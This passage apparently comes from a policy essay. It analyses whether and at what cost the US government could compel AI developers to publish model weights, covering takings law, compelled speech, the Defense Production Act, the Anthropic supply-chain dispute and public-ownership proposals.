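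An order to publish another model at K3's level would have given attackers little they couldn't already download. An order to publish the best American models would have given them a large new capability when most of the flaws found by Project Glasswing had no patch. A law that covered every model on sale would treat both releases the same way.

Commey recommends reviewing each model separately. The reviewer would list the groups that matter, estimate how soon each could get a substitute, and work out what protection defenders could have in place by then. The reviewer would often have to guess, because nobody has good measurements of how long adversaries take to find substitutes or how many attackers would depend on a public release.

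If the review blocked every model that was well ahead of the open ones, the order would mainly make developers publish what people already had. But K3 came close to the best American models on many general tests and was still far behind them at hacking. This suggests that a government could compare a model with open ones on its dangerous skills alone, and require the release of a model that was ahead in law or medicine but not in hacking.

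## What the US government can order and what it would owe

Even if the US government judged a model safe enough to publish, it would need legal authority to order publication, and it might have to pay the developer. No American court has ruled on an order to publish an AI model. The closest precedents come from disputes over pesticides, raisins and encryption software.

### Trade secrets as property

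A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable care to protect. The weights of a closed model almost certainly qualify, since customers can use the model without seeing them.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court considered what the government owes when it discloses such secrets. A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit data on its effects on health and the environment. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing its data. In 1978 Congress let the EPA disclose much of such data publicly and use it when judging competitors' applications. Monsanto sued under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation.

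The Court held that trade secrets are property and that disclosure can amount to taking them. It did not matter that Monsanto could still use the data afterwards, because the value of a secret lies in the advantage it gives over competitors. An AI developer could make the same argument about model weights, which it would still have after publishing them.

Whether the government owed Monsanto anything depended on what the law had promised when the company submitted the data.

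| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said about secrecy | Was disclosure a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No guarantee | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Guaranteed for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After September 1978 | The agency could disclose the data on stated terms | No |

The exception in the last row matters most for a release order. From 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and still chose to submit its data in exchange for permission to sell a pesticide. The Court saw this as a bargain, provided that the terms were rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

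The Court also refused to block disclosure of the data from the middle period, because Monsanto could seek compensation afterwards. The Fifth Amendment therefore allows the government to order a release but requires it to pay compensation. The United States paid nothing for the German chemical patents it seized, but only because their owners were wartime enemies.

### How much the government might owe

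Just compensation normally means the market value of what the owner lost. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* puts its value at about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day's trading. Much of that value comes from its staff, its customers and the models it has yet to build. But if publishing its current models reduced the total by a tenth (a figure chosen for illustration), the loss would be $175 billion.

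An order for a single model could cost much less. In the earlier invented example, same-day publication costs the developer $8.4 billion, or $4.2 billion if an open rival would have appeared after six months. If open rivals have already matched the model, the government would owe very little.

The two sides would also argue about how to measure the loss. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so losing half its sales for six months would cost it about $17 billion in revenue. The government could reply that the company was not making money on those sales. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic's operating margin for the quarter was negative 3%. Anthropic would answer that investors had paid for its future profits. A fall in its share price when the government announced the order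 would be useful evidence if a court could separate it from wider market movements.

The developer's suppliers could also lose money. According to Observer, Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic would still owe this money if a release order cut its revenue.

### Conditions in exchange for a benefit

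Supporters of Gold's law could try to use the exception in *Monsanto*. They could argue that publication is a condition of selling, since every developer would know the rule before offering a model to the public and could keep the model private if it disliked the rule.

The Supreme Court made that argument much harder to make in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal programme required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop to the government. The government cited *Monsanto* and argued that growers had chosen to enter the raisin market. The Court answered that selling produce is not a special benefit that the government may withhold until the seller gives up a constitutional right. It described *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous substances and information on their hazards. In 2002 a federal appeals court had similarly struck down a Massachusetts law that required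 cigarette companies, as a condition of selling in the state, to submit ingredient lists that the state could make public.

Congress could make an AI law more like the pesticide law by requiring a federal licence for dangerous models. An opinion article in Common Dreams proposes that developers should need a licence to sell shares to the public, and points out that Congress allowed private nuclear power in 1954 only under federal licence. The proposed licence would require independent evaluation, insurance and a power to pause development, but not publication. Adding a duty to publish would be awkward, because models would need a licence on the grounds that they are dangerous, and giving everyone their weights would increase the danger. Publishing their safety test results would fit the pesticide precedent much better.

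The government would have a stronger legal position if, in return for publication, it offered something that a developer has no right to expect, such as research money, time on public computers or the antitrust safe harbour. It could also pay for the training. Under standard defence contract rules, the government generally gets unlimited rights in non-commercial software developed entirely at its expense, including the right to publish it. In the invented example, a subsidy of $3.8 billion would let the developer break even with same-day release, which is less than half the $8.4 billion it might claim after compulsory release.

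However, the benefit must be large enough to tempt the developer. Anthropic held a Pentagon contract worth $200 million, about as much as it earned in a day during the third quarter of 2026. It would be very unlikely to give up exclusive control of a frontier model for that amount.

### Publication as compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A developer could therefore argue that an order to publish a model compels speech. Unlike a claim for compensation, this argument could block the order.

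The First Amendment argument depends on which parts of a model the order covers. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. The paper relies partly on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which a researcher challenged export rules that restricted publication of an encryption program. The courts that heard the case in the 1990s treated source code as expression because programmers read it to understand one another's ideas. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, which normally only machines read. The case never reached the Supreme Court and is not a binding precedent.

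A model's weights, which can be a list of 2.8 trillion numbers, are more like object code than source code. Nobody reads them to learn what the developer thinks, and the government would be ordering their release so that people could run the model. The compelled-speech objection is stronger for training code and stronger still for research notes, especially if developers had to write new explanations of their methods. An order covering only weights would therefore be easier to defend in court, but it would transfer the least know-how.

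Courts are more tolerant when the government makes a business disclose plain facts about its product, such as what it contains. This makes it easier to defend laws that require safety reports or summaries of training data. The same reasoning fits poorly with a law requiring a complete training recipe, because the recipe contains little that customers need to know about the product and competitors could use it to make their own.

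Mark and Scher are concerned with laws that restrict publication. If advocates of open models persuade courts that weights are speech, the government will find it harder to ban open models, but closed developers will also have a better case against being forced to publish.

### The Defense Production Act

A president might act without waiting for Congress by using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In February 2026 the Trump administration threatened to use it against Anthropic, which did not allow its model Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and on 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to agree.

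Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, describes several powers the Defense Production Act gives the government. The government often uses the act to put its orders ahead of other customers' orders. It can also make a company accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions the president chooses. These broader powers are largely untested, and the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Another part of the act lets the government collect information, and the Biden administration used it to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests.

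Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands the Pentagon could have made. The first was for the existing Claude without the contract's restrictions, and the act's broad wording on allocation arguably favours the government there. The second was for a Claude retrained to drop its refusals. That looks more like a new product, and the act does not clearly let the government order a company to make one. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress for very consequential government actions, would also count against the second demand. The First Amendment might too, if choosing how a model behaves is a form of expression.

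An order to hand over weights would fall between these two demands. The weights already exist, so the developer would not have to make anything. But a company that sells only hosted access does not supply weights to its customers, and by default the regulations let companies refuse orders for items they don't supply. The government would have its strongest case if it ordered the developer to deliver weights to the Pentagon or a few defence contractors. It would have a much harder time arguing that posting them online promotes national defence, since foreign armies could download them too. Even if the order were valid, the government might still owe the developer compensation.

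The administration never tested any of this. According to Lawfare, it had apparently dropped the threat by the Friday deadline and moved to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead. That stopped the Pentagon and its contractors from using Claude in defence work. The government made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each one in a different court. In August a federal judge in California ruled against the government. In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

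The two rulings differed mostly over motive. The law in the California case covers sabotage by an "adversary", and the judge found that this did not describe a company enforcing its contract in good faith. The law in the D.C. case also covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough. The question was "what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The D.C. judges also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim because they found that the Pentagon had acted over the contract, not the company's public views. Neither court had to decide whether training a model is a form of speech.

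Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

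Blacklisting a company does not give the government that company's technology, and the threat of blacklisting did not make Anthropic give way. If the ruling stands, though, it might encourage developers to release their weights to the Pentagon, but not to the public. National Law Review warns that the government could now treat an ordinary hosted service as a risk because its provider can cut off access or change the product. A developer that wanted defence contracts could remove much of that worry by giving the Pentagon a copy of the weights to run on the Pentagon's own computers.

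The Defense Production Act was due to expire in December 2026, according to *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026). Congress has extended it many times.

### Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI

A developer might also have to publish because it had promised to. Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and gave it $38 million, sued the company in a San Francisco court on 29 February 2024. The *Complaint* (2024) accused OpenAI of breach of contract, among other things. Musk's lawyers said he had supported the organisation on condition that it develop safe, open-source AI for the public's benefit. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that he wanted the court to order OpenAI to make its research and technology public.

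Such an order would have avoided much of the argument about compensation, because a court would have been enforcing the company's own commitment. But Musk withdrew that suit in June 2024 and brought a new one in federal court in August. By the 2026 trial, he was asking the court to return more than $130 billion to OpenAI's non-profit arm, remove Sam Altman and Greg Brockman from OpenAI's leadership, and reverse the company's restructuring. Gold and Delouya's CNN report, *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (2026), lists these demands and mentions no request to publish research.

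On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding. The jury therefore never considered whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their duty to its original mission, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk said he would appeal. The demand for publication seems to have dropped out of the case, so even if he wins, the case will set no precedent on whether a court could enforce a promise of openness.

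### Washington's restrictions on access

In 2026 the US government used its influence over AI developers mostly to restrict access to their models. The June directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline lasted only a few weeks. But according to the Cato Institute, Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House task force on superintelligence, has said that the administration would probably impose export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate".

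The White House has also gained influence over who gets models early. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, July 2026) cited a CNBC report that partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar Daybreak programme now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

Trump ordered model reviews in June, and by mid-October the administration had still not published the resulting framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the framework a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether developers could share them with foreign governments. The Cato Institute objects that a company cannot easily challenge a decision in court when the government gives no reasons and follows no published criteria.

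A future administration could use the same methods to obtain a release. It could hint that a developer's next model would pass review faster if the developer published its last one. The developer might then publish "voluntarily" and struggle to claim compensation, because it would have to prove that the government had forced it to publish. Rozenshtein similarly argues that the Defense Production Act can change a company's behaviour without the government having to win in court.

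A formal release order would conflict with export controls. Gold's law would have put Fable 5's weights online the day the model went on sale, before the June directive against its use by foreign nationals. Foreigners who had already downloaded the weights could have ignored the directive. If a control were already in force when a release order took effect, the developer could not obey both, because anyone in the world can download a file from a public website.

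US export rules generally don't apply to unclassified software that anyone can obtain without restriction. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. If Congress kept exempting published models, an order to release models would end the export controls on them.

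Congress could avoid the conflict by exempting export-controlled models from publication, but the exemption might then cover the frontier models that Gold wants released. Congress could instead order developers to license their weights to approved American companies. This would comply with export controls if the recipients kept foreign nationals from accessing the weights, which would be difficult for laboratories with many foreign researchers.

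### Public ownership instead of publication

A government that mainly wants the public to share in the profits from AI can do that without making developers publish their models. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50% tax on the biggest AI companies, payable in their own stock. According to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026), the tax would apply to companies with $200 million in annual AI sales, and to new companies when they reached that level. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business.

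Sanders estimates that the fund would hold $7 trillion and spend 5% of it each year on direct payments to Americans and other purposes. That is $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 per person if all of it were divided equally. He argues that the public deserves a share because AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge and the creative work of tens of millions of people. Someone could use the same argument to demand that companies publish their models, but the two policies would have very different effects.

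In the invented example, a fund that already owned half of the company would bear half of the $5 billion training cost and receive half of the $9.6 billion margin.

| | Total profit ($ billion) | Private owners' share ($ billion) | Public fund's share ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Same-day release | −3.8 | −3.8 | 0 |
| Fund already owns half | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The next model would still be worth building under public ownership, so the frontier should advance at about the same speed. Unlike a release order, public ownership would not lower prices or let anyone run a model that its provider refused to supply.

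New companies would be worse off than the table suggests. If a company raised the whole $5 billion from private investors and then owed half its stock when its sales passed $200 million, the investors would receive only $4.8 billion and lose money. This might protect established developers from new competitors. Investors in established companies might also doubt that the tax would be imposed only once, just as German chemical companies might have doubted a promise not to seize their patents again.

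Shares are property, as trade secrets are, so the tax would also face constitutional challenges. Investors would probably argue that it was really a taking, or that it was a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. The amounts would be large, since half of Anthropic was worth about $875 billion at the end of its first day of trading.

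Public ownership would also make a later release order less likely. The fund would bear half of any loss in the companies' value, so every American who received its payments would have a reason to oppose publication. The article in Common Dreams similarly predicts that if AI shares are sold to pension funds, the funds' members will have a financial interest in defeating any proposal to slow frontier AI development.
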